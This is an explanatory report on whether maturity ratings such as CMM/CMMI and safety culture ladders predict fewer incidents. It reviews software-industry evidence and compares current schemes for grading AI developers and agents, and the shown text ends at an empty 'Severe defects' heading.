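# Do Maturity Ratings of Safety Practice Predict Fewer Incidents? Evidence from Software and Industry, and Its Bearing on AI Developers

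## What a maturity rating is and what it would mean for it to predict incidents

A maturity rating is a judgement, usually a number from 1 to 5, about how well developed an organisation's working practices are. Assessors assign it by comparing the organisation with a maturity model, which describes levels of practice from improvised work at the bottom to measured and steadily improving work at the top. Software companies have sought such ratings since the late 1980s, and construction firms, oil companies and hospitals use similar scales for safety. The CMMI Institute, which maintains the best-known model, now offers a version for artificial intelligence (AI).

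A buyer who prefers a supplier rated level 3 to one rated level 1 is using the rating as a forecast. The forecast may be sound, but a rating describes present practice. We need separate evidence to show that organisations with higher ratings later have fewer defects, accidents or other incidents, and the kind of evidence we need depends on how assessors determine the rating.

### Two roots

The software ladder grew out of factory quality control. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) traces its principles to the statistical methods that Walter Shewhart promoted in the 1930s. The idea of stages came from the "quality management maturity grid" in Philip Crosby's *Quality Is Free* (1979). *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* (Goncalves Filho and Waterson) lists the grid's five stages as uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty.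 At the first stage, managers have no notion of quality as something to manage, and by the last, quality management is an essential part of how the company runs. The grid also tracks, among other things, how the company handles problems and what quality costs as a share of sales.

Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. In 1986 Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense funds, and added the maturity levels. The federal government had asked for a way to assess its software contractors. The institute released the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1991. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), applies well beyond software.

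The safety ladders also draw on the work of the sociologist Ron Westrum, who distinguished three types of organisation by how they treat information. According to *The case for change*, an article on the wellbeing of aviation workers, pathological organisations hide information, bureaucratic ones restrain it and generative ones value it. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked on safety with the oil company Shell, expanded the three types into five stages, replacing "bureaucratic" with "calculative": pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. Roughly, a reactive organisation acts after an accident, a calculative one manages safety through systems and figures, and a proactive one looks for trouble before it arrives. Goncalves Filho and Waterson say the change was made to draw finer distinctions and to use words that people in industry already used. A safety culture ladder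 is any staged model of this kind, including the Dutch certification scheme called the Safety Culture Ladder.

Some maturity models draw on both of these sources. *Towards a Mature Safety Culture* (Lardner, Fleming and Joyner, 2001) describes a model that borrows the structure of the CMM and applies it to ten elements of safety culture, including visible management commitment, safety training, and trust between managers and front-line staff. Its levels run from "emerging" to "continually improving", and, as in the CMM, organisations should not try to skip a level. The model suits only organisations that obey health and safety law, already have an adequate safety management system, and have most of their accidents for reasons other than technical failure. Because the model assumes that the engineering is adequate, a high rating does not certify that it is.

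### What the five levels require

The CMM's levels are the template for much of what followed.

| Level | Name | What the organisation has in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Nothing in particular. People improvise, and success depends on who they are. |
| 2 | Repeatable | Basic project management: realistic plans, tracking of cost and schedule, control over requirements and versions, quality assurance. Teams can repeat earlier successes on similar projects. |
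| 3 | Defined | A documented standard process for the whole organisation, which each project adapts to its needs, plus training and peer review of work. |
| 4 | Managed | Numerical quality goals and detailed measurements, so that managers can tell an unusual result from ordinary variation. |
| 5 | Optimizing | Continuous improvement based on those measurements. Teams trace defects to their causes and change the process to prevent a recurrence. |

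Levels 2 to 5 of the CMM contain 18 "key process areas", such as project planning at level 2 and defect prevention at level 5. The level names can mislead because they have since shifted, so that "Managed" was level 4 in the CMM but is level 2 in CMMI. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* adds a level 0 for organisations where work may not get finished.

Two features of the scale matter for prediction. First, Paulk and colleagues describe it as ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the model does not imply that moving from level 1 to 2 should remove as many defects as moving from 4 to 5. Second, levels 4 and 5 were largely theoretical in 1993. So few organisations had reached them that the institute defined them partly by analogy with other industries.

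### From documents and interviews to one number

An appraisal is the formal assessment that leads to a rating. In a CMM appraisal, a trained team first has people at the site fill in a questionnaire and uses the answers to decide what to examine more closely. The team then visits the site, interviews staff and managers, and reads documents. Finally, it writes up strengths and weaknesses and produces a profile showing which key process areas the organisation satisfies.

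A maturity level is several steps removed from the evidence behind it. For example, one practice under project planning is that staff estimate the size of software by a documented procedure. To check this, the appraisal team might read the procedure, look at some actual estimates and ask engineers whether they follow it. This practice supports the goal of documenting estimates for use in planning and tracking. An organisation satisfies the project planning area if it meets all three of the area's goals, and it is at level 2 if it satisfies all six areas at that level. In the later appraisal method for CMMI (Software Engineering Institute, 2001), the team also rates the goals first, then decides on the process areas, then determines the maturity level.

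The team has to use judgement at almost every step. For example, an organisation may reach a goal through a practice that the model does not list, and the team must decide whether the substitute is good enough. Slides from Carnegie Mellon (2005) describe a four-point scale for practices, from "fully implemented" to "not implemented". The scale was meant to direct a team's attention to where it was most needed, but in use it had become closer to a formula.

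A rating can also depend on the purpose of the visit. Paulk and colleagues distinguish assessments, which are collaborative and help a company find out what to fix, from evaluations, which help a customer choose or monitor a contractor and are more like audits, with money at stake. Even two rounds of the same method can give different results, because "the organisation" might mean a division, a site or a single product line, and because the team looks at only some of its projects. A company that advertises level 5 may be describing only one part of itself, so anyone testing whether the rating predicts incidents has to count the incidents in that same part.

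The CMMI Institute has since tightened some of this. A certified lead appraiser must lead any formal appraisal, according to its *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026). For benchmark appraisals, which let an organisation compare itself with others, its *CMMI Appraisal Random Sample Generation Policy* requires the institute's system to generate the sample. This should make it harder for a company to put forward only its best work.

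Safety culture ladders often work differently. At BP's Dalmeny oil terminal in Scotland, Lardner and colleagues used two-hour workshops in which about 75 staff and contractors identified the site's level themselves. A rating produced this way is close to a measure of what researchers call safety climate, which is what employees say about safety at a given time. Safety culture usually means the deeper assumptions and values that guide what people do, which are harder to measure. Two organisations "at level 3" on different ladders may have very little in common.

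### The staged rule

Most maturity models descended from the CMM follow a staged rule, which grants a level only when every practice required at that level and below is in place. In a simplified version, where an assessor scores each area of practice from 1 to 5, the rating is the lowest score. Suppose that company A scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 in four areas, and company B scores 2 in all four. A is rated at level 1 and B at level 2, although A's average is 4 to B's 2 and most people would guess that A is better run.

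Real schemes are more detailed. The CMM assigns each area to a single level, and the team decides whether the organisation satisfies it, rather than scoring it from 1 to 5. The effect is much the same, because a company with excellent peer reviews (level 3) and a serious defect prevention programme (level 5) stays at level 1 if it cannot track versions of its own software, a level 2 area. CMMI also has "capability levels", from 0 to 3, for individual practice areas. A profile of those levels would show what is unusual about company A, which the single maturity level does not show.

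Paulk and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that advanced practices need a foundation. They say that peer reviews do little good if managers drop them whenever a deadline approaches, and that processes without this foundation fail "at the very point they are needed most". They concede that a level 1 organisation can still benefit from practices that belong to higher levels.

The lowest score is a sensible predictor of incidents if most of them result from a company's weakest practice, and in that case B may be safer than A. If each practice reduces risk more or less independently, A is probably safer and the rating ranks the two companies in the wrong order. A more careful appraisal would not fix this, because the problem is how the scores are combined. Only evidence can show which account is closer to the truth, and the answer may well differ between a software project and a refinery.

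### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that maturity ratings "work" could mean any of these:

- Prediction: organisations with higher ratings have fewer incidents later.
- Causation: raising an organisation's rating lowers its incidents.
- Construct validity: the rating measures the quality it is named after, which for a safety rating is safety.

Prediction is the least demanding claim to make for a rating. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) defines predictive validity as the usefulness of assessment scores in predicting future performance. Researchers test it by correlating the scores with some measure of results. Goldenson and colleagues suggest that it may be the most important kind of validity. That seems right for a buyer choosing between two suppliers, who needs to know only that the level 4 supplier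 will have fewer failures, not why.

A survey that asks managers for both their maturity level and their accident record shows an association at one moment, which is weaker than a forecast. Some of that association may even arise because accidents affect ratings. An assessor who knows about last year's fatal accident is likely to mark the site down for it.

A manager deciding whether to spend two years moving up a level needs to know whether that would reduce incidents, and so does a government considering making ratings compulsory. A correlation alone can't show this, because well-funded, careful firms may be more likely to seek a rating and would have had fewer incidents anyway. This kind of difference between rated and unrated organisations, which existed before the rating, is called a selection effect. Selection can also hide a real benefit. If firms in dangerous lines of work are the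 most eager to be rated, the rated group could have more accidents than the unrated group even though every firm in it became safer.

A rating has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The CMM measures how an organisation manages its software process. It leaves out expertise in the field the software is for, the choice of technology, and how to hire and keep competent people, all of which Paulk and colleagues call crucial to a project's success. A safety rating might likewise measure the quality of a firm's paperwork but not how people behave on a night shift. Such a rating could still predict incidents, for instance if good paperwork and safe work both result from having enough staff. But it could stop predicting them if firms improved only their paperwork.

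The terminology varies. Goldenson and colleagues use "construct validity" for the extent to which different assessment methods measure the same concept. This is a narrower test, since two methods could measure the same concept without measuring safety. Goldenson and colleagues also list content validity (whether the questions cover the subject, largely a matter for expert judgement) and concurrent validity (whether different methods give equivalent scores). A rating can have both of these even if nobody has checked it against incidents.

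Paulk and colleagues originally claimed that maturity under the CMM "helps to predict a project's ability to meet its goals". As an organisation matures, its results should land closer to their targets and vary less around them, and the targets themselves should improve. If ten similar projects are all due on May 1, for example, the average delivery date should move towards May 1 and the spread should shrink. These targets covered cost, schedule, functionality and quality, but not injuries or disasters. Paulk and colleagues added that results vary more for unprecedented systems, because the technologies are new, and that the model does not guarantee that a product will succeed.

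### What counts as an incident

Andrew Hale, a safety researcher quoted by Goncalves Filho and Waterson, says one problem with safety culture is "deciding what you should measure as the outcome". The possible outcomes differ a good deal, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

Defects found before release are the easiest outcome for a software team to count, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because a high number can mean bad code or good testing. Defect density, the number of defects divided by the size of the software, at least allows comparison between products of different sizes. For example, 30 defects in 10,000 lines is 3 per thousand lines, while 40 in 40,000 is 1 per thousand. Another measure is the share of all defects that the team removes before release, but the team can't know the total until customers have used the product for a while. Failures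 in use are closer to what people care about than any of these measures.

In industry, the usual outcomes are minor injuries and, much more rarely, major accidents. A bare count of these is close to useless because it ignores exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. If one site has 10 injuries in a year over 2 million hours worked and another has 6 over 500,000 hours, the rates are 5 and 12 injuries per million hours, so the site with fewer injuries is more dangerous. For software, exposure might be hours of operation, and for an AI model, the amount of use. Among the performance categories in the CMMI Institute's guidance, defect density and mean time between failures have a denominator built in, but "safety incidents" is only a count, so a company that doubled its workforce and changed nothing else could expect the figure to double.

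Incident counts also depend on whether people report incidents. After the workshops at Dalmeny, staff set up their own near-miss reporting system, which soon received about three reports a day. Lardner and colleagues reasonably present this as progress, but on a chart of reported near misses it would look as if safety had suddenly got worse. Deaths and large fires are much harder to leave unreported, so they are better evidence in that respect.

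Major accidents are rare, which makes them hard to use as a measure of safety. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident each year and another has a 1 in 200 chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second about 95%. If both did, researchers could infer almost nothing about which plant was safer, even though the first is twice as dangerous. To detect a difference of that size, they need data from a very large number of plant-years, or they have to study milder, more common outcomes and argue that those are a good proxy for major accidents.

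## How AI developers are being graded

Most grades that AI developers receive today are not maturity ratings in the CMM's sense. A panel of outside experts gives the leading companies letter grades, a research group scores their published safety policies in percentages, and a recent proposal defines levels of audit depth. One scheme extends the CMMI's maturity levels to AI, but no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) is known to hold a rating under it.

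### A maturity model for AI

That scheme is CMMI AI Maturity (AIM), which came out in the summer of 2026 as an expansion of the CMMI model. All 31 of the model's practice areas now have some content on AI. CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026) lists 157 additions specific to AI, spread across 126 of the 276 practices. The other 150 practices, more than half, are the same for a company that trains language models as for one that writes payroll software.

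AIM groups this material into eight domains: data, development, people, safety, security, services, suppliers and "virtual", which means working together remotely. ISACA, the professional association that CMMI Institute belongs to, says the safety domain covers individual AI products and society, and aims to make AI-related harm less likely and less severe. But the institute emphasizes development, services, data and security in the summary that gives the counts.

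Another edition of CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026) shows that AIM is for organisations that buy or use AI as well as those that build it. A hospital that bought a scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models could in principle hold the same AIM level, although the worst accidents they could cause are very different.

Appraisers use the established CMMI methods, adapted to AI, and certified lead appraisers can take a further course on planning and scoping these appraisals. The result is a separate benchmark that does not change any existing CMMI rating. On its product page, *CMMI AIM*, the CMMI Institute offers appraisal at "progressive maturity levels", so the staged rule presumably applies here too.

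Before the launch, CMMI Institute piloted AIM at IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), a contractor. People from Benchmarked, CommandTec and KPMG led or served on the appraisals. In announcing the pilot, ISACA wrote that the participants had helped to validate that appraisers can apply AIM reliably "across diverse industries and domains". Three organisations are weak evidence for that, especially as all three sell technical services. IBM Consulting also sponsored the working group that wrote AIM's content, and Infosys contributed to both the content and the assessment method. The announcement includes no scores, and no figures on whether two teams of appraisers would reach the same result.

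GTSC gave a fuller account in ISACA's *Case Study How CMMI AI Maturity Shaped GTSC's AI Strategy*. Its teams were already using AI, often effectively, but separately and without common rules. After the pilot, GTSC appointed a chief AI officer and issued its first company-wide policy on AI security. It advises others to read the findings as "risk ratings, not grades", because appraisers flag anything in doubt. The results it reports are mostly about speed and include no incident counts. For example, one modernisation job took about one month, compared with an estimate of three to four months without AI. GTSC plans its AIM benchmark appraisal for 2027.

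The closest thing to a maturity rating for a frontier developer is one held by Alibaba Cloud. CMMI Institute's *Alibaba Cloud Feitian (Hangzhou) Cloud Computing Technology Co., Ltd*, an entry in its public register, records an ordinary level 5 CMMI rating for development, held by the company's technical service department and valid from July 2024 to July 2027. The department builds platforms for customers, including some for AI, and the entry does not mention Qwen, Alibaba's own family of models. An earlier entry, CMMI Institute's *Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd*, records another level 5 rating for a technical services unit, which expired in June 2025. The Chinese AI company iFLYTEK (2024) has also announced an ordinary level 5 rating. None of these ratings measures how safely a company trains and releases its models.

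### Grading from public evidence

The best-known grades come from people with no inside access. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and this is the fourth edition of its index. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and sorted them into six domains:

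- risk assessment, which is mostly about testing models for dangerous capabilities
- current harms, including benchmark results and past incidents
- safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
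- information sharing.

The evidence came from model cards, research papers, benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey that the institute sent to each company. Seven experts in AI research and governance then gave letter grades, each in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights, so a reviewer could weight one indicator in a domain far more heavily than the others. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US college scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

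| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F (in one domain) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F (in three) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F (in two) |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F (in three) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F (in four) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F (in five) |

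In one passage the institute gives OpenAI a C+ instead of a C. The C is probably right, because the other grades all look rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences in score. Alibaba Cloud passes and xAI fails, yet their scores are closer together than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both get a C.

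The 37 indicators cover practice, results, openness and policy positions. Some of the practice indicators look at specific measures, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The results indicators include a new one for major safety incidents and how the company responded. On openness, reviewers could give a company credit for filling in the institute's own survey. On policy, they could give credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Anyone testing whether good practice predicts fewer incidents would first have to remove the incidents from the grade.

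The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Companies also control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency. The institute has no indicator for spending on security to protect a model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it, because companies rarely disclose that spending. It also says its approach may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Its reviewers found signs of the same problem in the governance domain, where they judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies.

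It is hard to say how much the grades depend on openness, but the five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that did not. xAI failed to submit answers for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Careful companies may also be more forthcoming, but we would see the same pattern if the index measured openness more than safety.

Outsiders also can't check how much the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Grades of B, C and D have the same average as three Cs.

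SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, takes a narrower approach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored only the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A framework scores 0% on a subject it does not mention and 50% on one it addresses moderately well, and a firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, which makes them easier to check.

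Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They calculated that a company would score 51% if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision from any of the 12 frameworks. Risk governance had the most room for improvement, since such a company would score 75% there, compared with a median of 20%.

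Stelling and colleagues rated companies' documents by checking whether each commitment was present, so a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it was too high to catch a danger in time. They did not score whether companies keep their commitments, and they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. A company with strong practices but sparse documents would score too low. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between 18% and 51% could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which should not be taken for granted.

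Five companies appear in both ratings, in nearly the same order. Anthropic is first in both, OpenAI is second and xAI is last. Only the order of Meta and Google DeepMind differs. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, while the Future of Life Institute's panel puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments, where Meta's framework is stronger, while other assessors also consider factors such as published safety research. The agreement on the other companies is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were fully independent. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but it took its indicators for the safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

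The two groups agree much less about what counts as good. Anthropic's framework got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the panel. Anthropic had replaced the framework in between, in February 2026, but one reviewer described the new version as a retreat, so the revision probably doesn't explain the whole gap. (SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its current figures may differ from these.)

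### Averages, minimums and gates

Both ratings are averages, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which the staged rule does not allow. If the institute instead graded each company by its lowest domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail. Anthropic's lead comes largely from its B+ for information sharing and its B for governance, which would not raise its grade under that rule.

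The harsher rule has some merit, because publishing the instructions a company gives its most capable model won't help much if the company can't control that model. But the rule gives Meta, which failed one domain, the same grade as Mistral, which failed five, and so discards information that a customer might want. The average weights all six domains equally, so information sharing counts as much as existential safety. Few people who worry about catastrophic accidents would choose that weighting.

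Designers can also combine the two methods. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a maturity model for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. Each assessment covers one released version of an agent and awards it zero to seven "stripes". The maturity model has 40 capabilities, such as preventing endless runs, protecting secrets, and controlling actions with serious consequences. Language models rate each capability from 0 to 3, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a weighted score, with one stripe for every 12.5 points. The agent must also pass three "gates", or sets of minimum requirements, so a high score can't compensate for a missing safety feature. To get more than two stripes, it must show the safety behaviours in actual runs.

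Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents written in Python, using only code and documentation. Without evidence from runs, an agent could get at most two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The level of the other 12 remained undecided because the judges had not seen the files they needed. The minimum requirements for each level determined the results, not the weights in the score.

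The team then checked whether the levels were repeatable. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. The same problem could affect human appraisers, who also see only a sample of an organisation's work. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they say the levels have not yet been validated. They have proposed a validation study, but until someone carries it out, we don't know whether agents with higher levels cause fewer incidents.

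### How hard the auditor looked

AgentStripes records the strength of the evidence separately from the rating. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a separate scale for audits, with four AI Assurance Levels that show how much confidence an outsider can place in an auditor's conclusions. Unlike maturity levels, these grade the depth of the audit rather than the developer's practices, so a company with poor practices could have had a level 3 audit while one with excellent practices has had only a level 1 audit.

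At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The audit can reveal dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but it can't show whether staff follow the company's written procedures. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

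Level 2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors gather most of their own evidence and check that the model they are testing is the one the company has deployed. They should notice negligence and cherry-picked test results, though not a determined effort to hide something.

The two highest levels involve continuous access to the whole company. At level 3, auditors should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. At level 4, they assume that the company is actively trying to cheat and use methods like those for verifying arms control treaties, with unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware. Neither level is feasible yet, but Brundage and colleagues think that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment starts soon. For now they recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and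 level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. By comparison, the CMMI rating of Alibaba Cloud's technical service department is valid for three years.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If Brundage and colleagues are right about how long audits take, the companies can do no more than start their audits by the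 first deadline, and a level 2 audit would continue well past the second.

The five schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What it grades | Evidence | Who assesses | Levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMI AIM | An organisation's practices in building, buying or using AI | Documents and interviews, under CMMI appraisal methods | Certified lead appraisers and their teams | Yes, maturity levels |
| AI Safety Index | Nine companies' safety practices, openness and record of harm | Public material and a voluntary survey | Seven outside experts | No, averaged letter grades |
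| SaferAI's ratings | Published safety frameworks | The text of the frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | No, percentages |
| AI Assurance Levels | The depth of an audit | From short tests and company statements (level 1) to continuous access and hardware checks (level 4) | Independent auditors | Yes, four, for the audit only |
| AgentStripes | One released version of an AI agent | Code and documentation, plus actual runs above two stripes | Language models, with fixed rules that set the level | Yes, eight (0 to 7 stripes) |

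## The case that higher software maturity means fewer defects

Many people in software think that an organisation can steadily reduce its defects by managing how it works. Mark Paulk, lead author of the 1993 description of the CMM, called this belief "widespread, but not universal" in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005). There is a plausible mechanism for it, and several studies found that defects fell as maturity rose. But most of the best data comes from inside single companies, and a comparison across a more varied set of projects found a much weaker link.

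### How better practices should reduce defects

Suppose an analyst specifies that a stock-control system should deduct an item when it ships, but the customer needs it to do so when someone orders the item. If a colleague notices while reading the specification, the analyst only has to rewrite a sentence. If nobody notices until the system is in use, the customer sells stock it does not have, and programmers have to change the code, test it again and repair the records.

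The CMM requires peer review at level 3. Someone other than the author reads each specification, design and piece of code before the next stage builds on it, so the team is more likely to catch problems early, when they cost less to fix. At level 4, teams measure how well this works. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) describes a measure called phase containment, the share of problems introduced in a phase that the team catches in that same phase. If designers introduce 100 problems and design reviews catch 75, containment is 75%. The team can't know the true total at the time, so it estimates the total from similar past projects and corrects it as more problems appear. At Motorola, if a project's containment fell below 85%, the team had to find out why its reviews and tests were missing problems.

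At level 5, teams also sort past problems by root cause, find the few causes behind most of them, and change the process to make those problems rarer. For example, if many design problems came from two teams using different units, the company might require every interface document to state its units.

The gains from containing more problems and from introducing fewer should multiply. In an invented example, a project introduces 100 design problems and contains 75% of them, so 25 escape to later phases. Raising containment to 85% cuts that to 15. If causal analysis then reduces the number of problems introduced from 100 to 60, only 9 escape. Modest improvements at each step could therefore produce a large difference between level 2 and level 5.

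### Motorola's 34 projects

Diaz and Sligo, who worked at Motorola, reported a difference of about that size. They compared 34 projects in the company's Government Electronics Division, where some 350 engineers developed software.

| Level | Defects per million assembly-equivalent lines | Projects | Productivity relative to level 2 | Speed relative to an older, similar project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
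| 1 | not available | 3 | not available | 1.0 |
| 2 | 890 | 9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 411 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 205 | 8 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 126 | 9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

"Assembly-equivalent" lines are lines of source code multiplied by a factor that adjusts for differences between programming languages. In an example from Diaz and Sligo, 500,000 assembly-equivalent lines correspond to about 100,000 lines of source code. At that ratio, defects fell from about 4.5 per thousand lines of source code at level 2 to 0.6 at level 5. Each step up cut the rate by roughly half, except the last, which cut it by somewhat less.

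Speed and productivity fell between levels 2 and 3, which Diaz and Sligo attributed to asking staff to learn too many new procedures at once. They still thought the programme paid for itself many times over. For a project of 100,000 lines, they estimated that working at level 5 instead of level 2 would save $611,200 in rework, at a cost of $90,180 for process improvement. Their estimate assumes that maturity explains the whole difference in defects, and it seems to leave out most of what the division had spent in earlier years to move up the levels.

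Maturity probably does not explain the whole difference. Motorola was also running Six Sigma, a programme to reduce defects, and another programme that aimed to develop products ten times faster. Diaz and Sligo themselves say that the improvements are not entirely due to rising maturity.

The projects also rated their own maturity, and a team that knows it has few defects may well give itself higher scores. Every quarter, each project scored its practices from 1 to 10, and it was placed at a level if it averaged at least 7 in every process area that level required. Outside assessors had placed the division at level 4 in November 1995. They judged its written policies to be at level 5 but did not check whether projects followed the level 5 policies, so the nine level 5 projects had only their own scores to support that rating.

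Another problem is that most of the projects were unfinished. Motorola adjusted for this by dividing defects by the amount of code "earned" so far, but a design mistake can stay hidden until final testing, which a young project has not reached. The Motorola division was trying to start all its new projects at level 5. If the level 5 projects were the youngest as a result, the table makes them look better than they were.

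Finally, these are defects that the team introduced in one phase of development and found in a later one. They are not failures in use, and a team that tested badly would also have a low count.

### What the early reviews found

Motorola's results were typical of what companies published at the time. El Emam and Briand (1997) collected many similar accounts in their review of the costs and benefits of software process improvement. At Schlumberger, an oil services company, one group almost halved the defect density of its products. A Raytheon software laboratory went from level 1 to level 3 in five years, while rework fell from 41% to 11% of project costs.

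Every case study that El Emam and Briand cited was a success story. Companies rarely publicise a programme that failed, and organisations at low maturity levels often lack the defect records needed to document a failure. The case studies therefore show that large improvements are possible, but not how common they are. The same caution applies to Carnegie Mellon's 2004 slides summarising results from 23 organisations or cases using CMMI. Seven reported measured improvements in quality. The others may have improved without measuring it, or measured quality and found nothing worth presenting.

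Surveys avoid some of this because they can include organisations that made little progress. Goldenson and colleagues describe a survey of 138 people from 56 organisations, one to three years after their assessments. Almost a quarter of respondents at level 1 rated their products only fair or poor, while everyone at level 3 rated theirs good or excellent. Nearly two-thirds of those at level 3 chose "excellent", compared with fewer than a tenth at levels 1 and 2. These are opinions, and people who have spent years on an improvement programme may be inclined to rate its results favourably. However, managers in charge of process improvement gave much the same answers as senior developers, who had less reason to favour the programme.

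A few early researchers counted defects. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes a study of one organisation in which projects that followed more of the CMM's practices delivered fewer defects to customers, even after the researchers allowed for software size and staff ability. The benefit shrank as practice improved. In another organisation, McGarry and colleagues compared 15 projects and found differences in the expected direction, but no strong evidence that ratings predicted performance.

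The consultant Capers Jones reported the largest difference, with 90% fewer defects at the top of his firm's seven-level scale than at the bottom. Many of his clients had never counted their defects, so the firm filled the gaps with figures from similar companies that had. This makes the result hard to rely on, particularly at the bottom of the scale, where missing records are most likely.

Missing records can also make a real relationship between maturity and defects look weak or disappear. If researchers have to leave out low-maturity organisations, they are comparing only fairly good organisations with very good ones. So a null result from this period is not strong evidence that maturity makes no difference.

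El Emam and Briand concluded that none of the studies they reviewed established that process improvement had caused the benefits. Organisations typically took about two years to move from level 1 to level 2, and about two more to reach level 3. In that time a company can also buy better tools, hire better engineers or become more experienced at the work. There was some evidence that automated tools and the ability of individual engineers improved results.

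Two studies also raise doubts about the levels themselves. One looked at which practices organisations adopt first and found that design and code reviews came at the very beginning, although the assessment method of the time put them at level 3. If reviews account for much of the reduction in defects, a level 1 organisation that already holds them may have most of the benefit without the rating. The other study, of information systems departments, found that a combined maturity score was related to one measure of success even though three of its four components were not. The level can therefore predict results while giving a manager little idea which practices to copy.

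### Following one company up the levels

Following one organisation as its maturity level changes is a better way to separate the effect of maturity from other factors. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, did this with 30 software products from a major IT firm. Products developed at higher maturity had higher quality. The extra procedures took effort, but having fewer defects to fix saved more, so the products took less work overall and were delivered faster.

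An earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), describes the design in more detail, apparently for the same 30 products. The study used records from 1984 to 1996 on a system of 3.5 million lines for planning materials. It measured quality by the defects the developer found before delivery and those the customer then found in acceptance tests. Its statistical models controlled for each product's size and, depending on the outcome, for its complexity or how unclear the customer's requirements were.

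Higher maturity was associated with fewer defects in the developer's own tests. It had no further effect on the defects customers found once the quality of the delivered software was taken into account. This fits the expected mechanism, in which reviews keep problems out of the software before final testing. A 1% improvement in quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. Each initiative improved quality by less than the one before, so the first increases in maturity probably brought most of the benefit.

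### Severe defects

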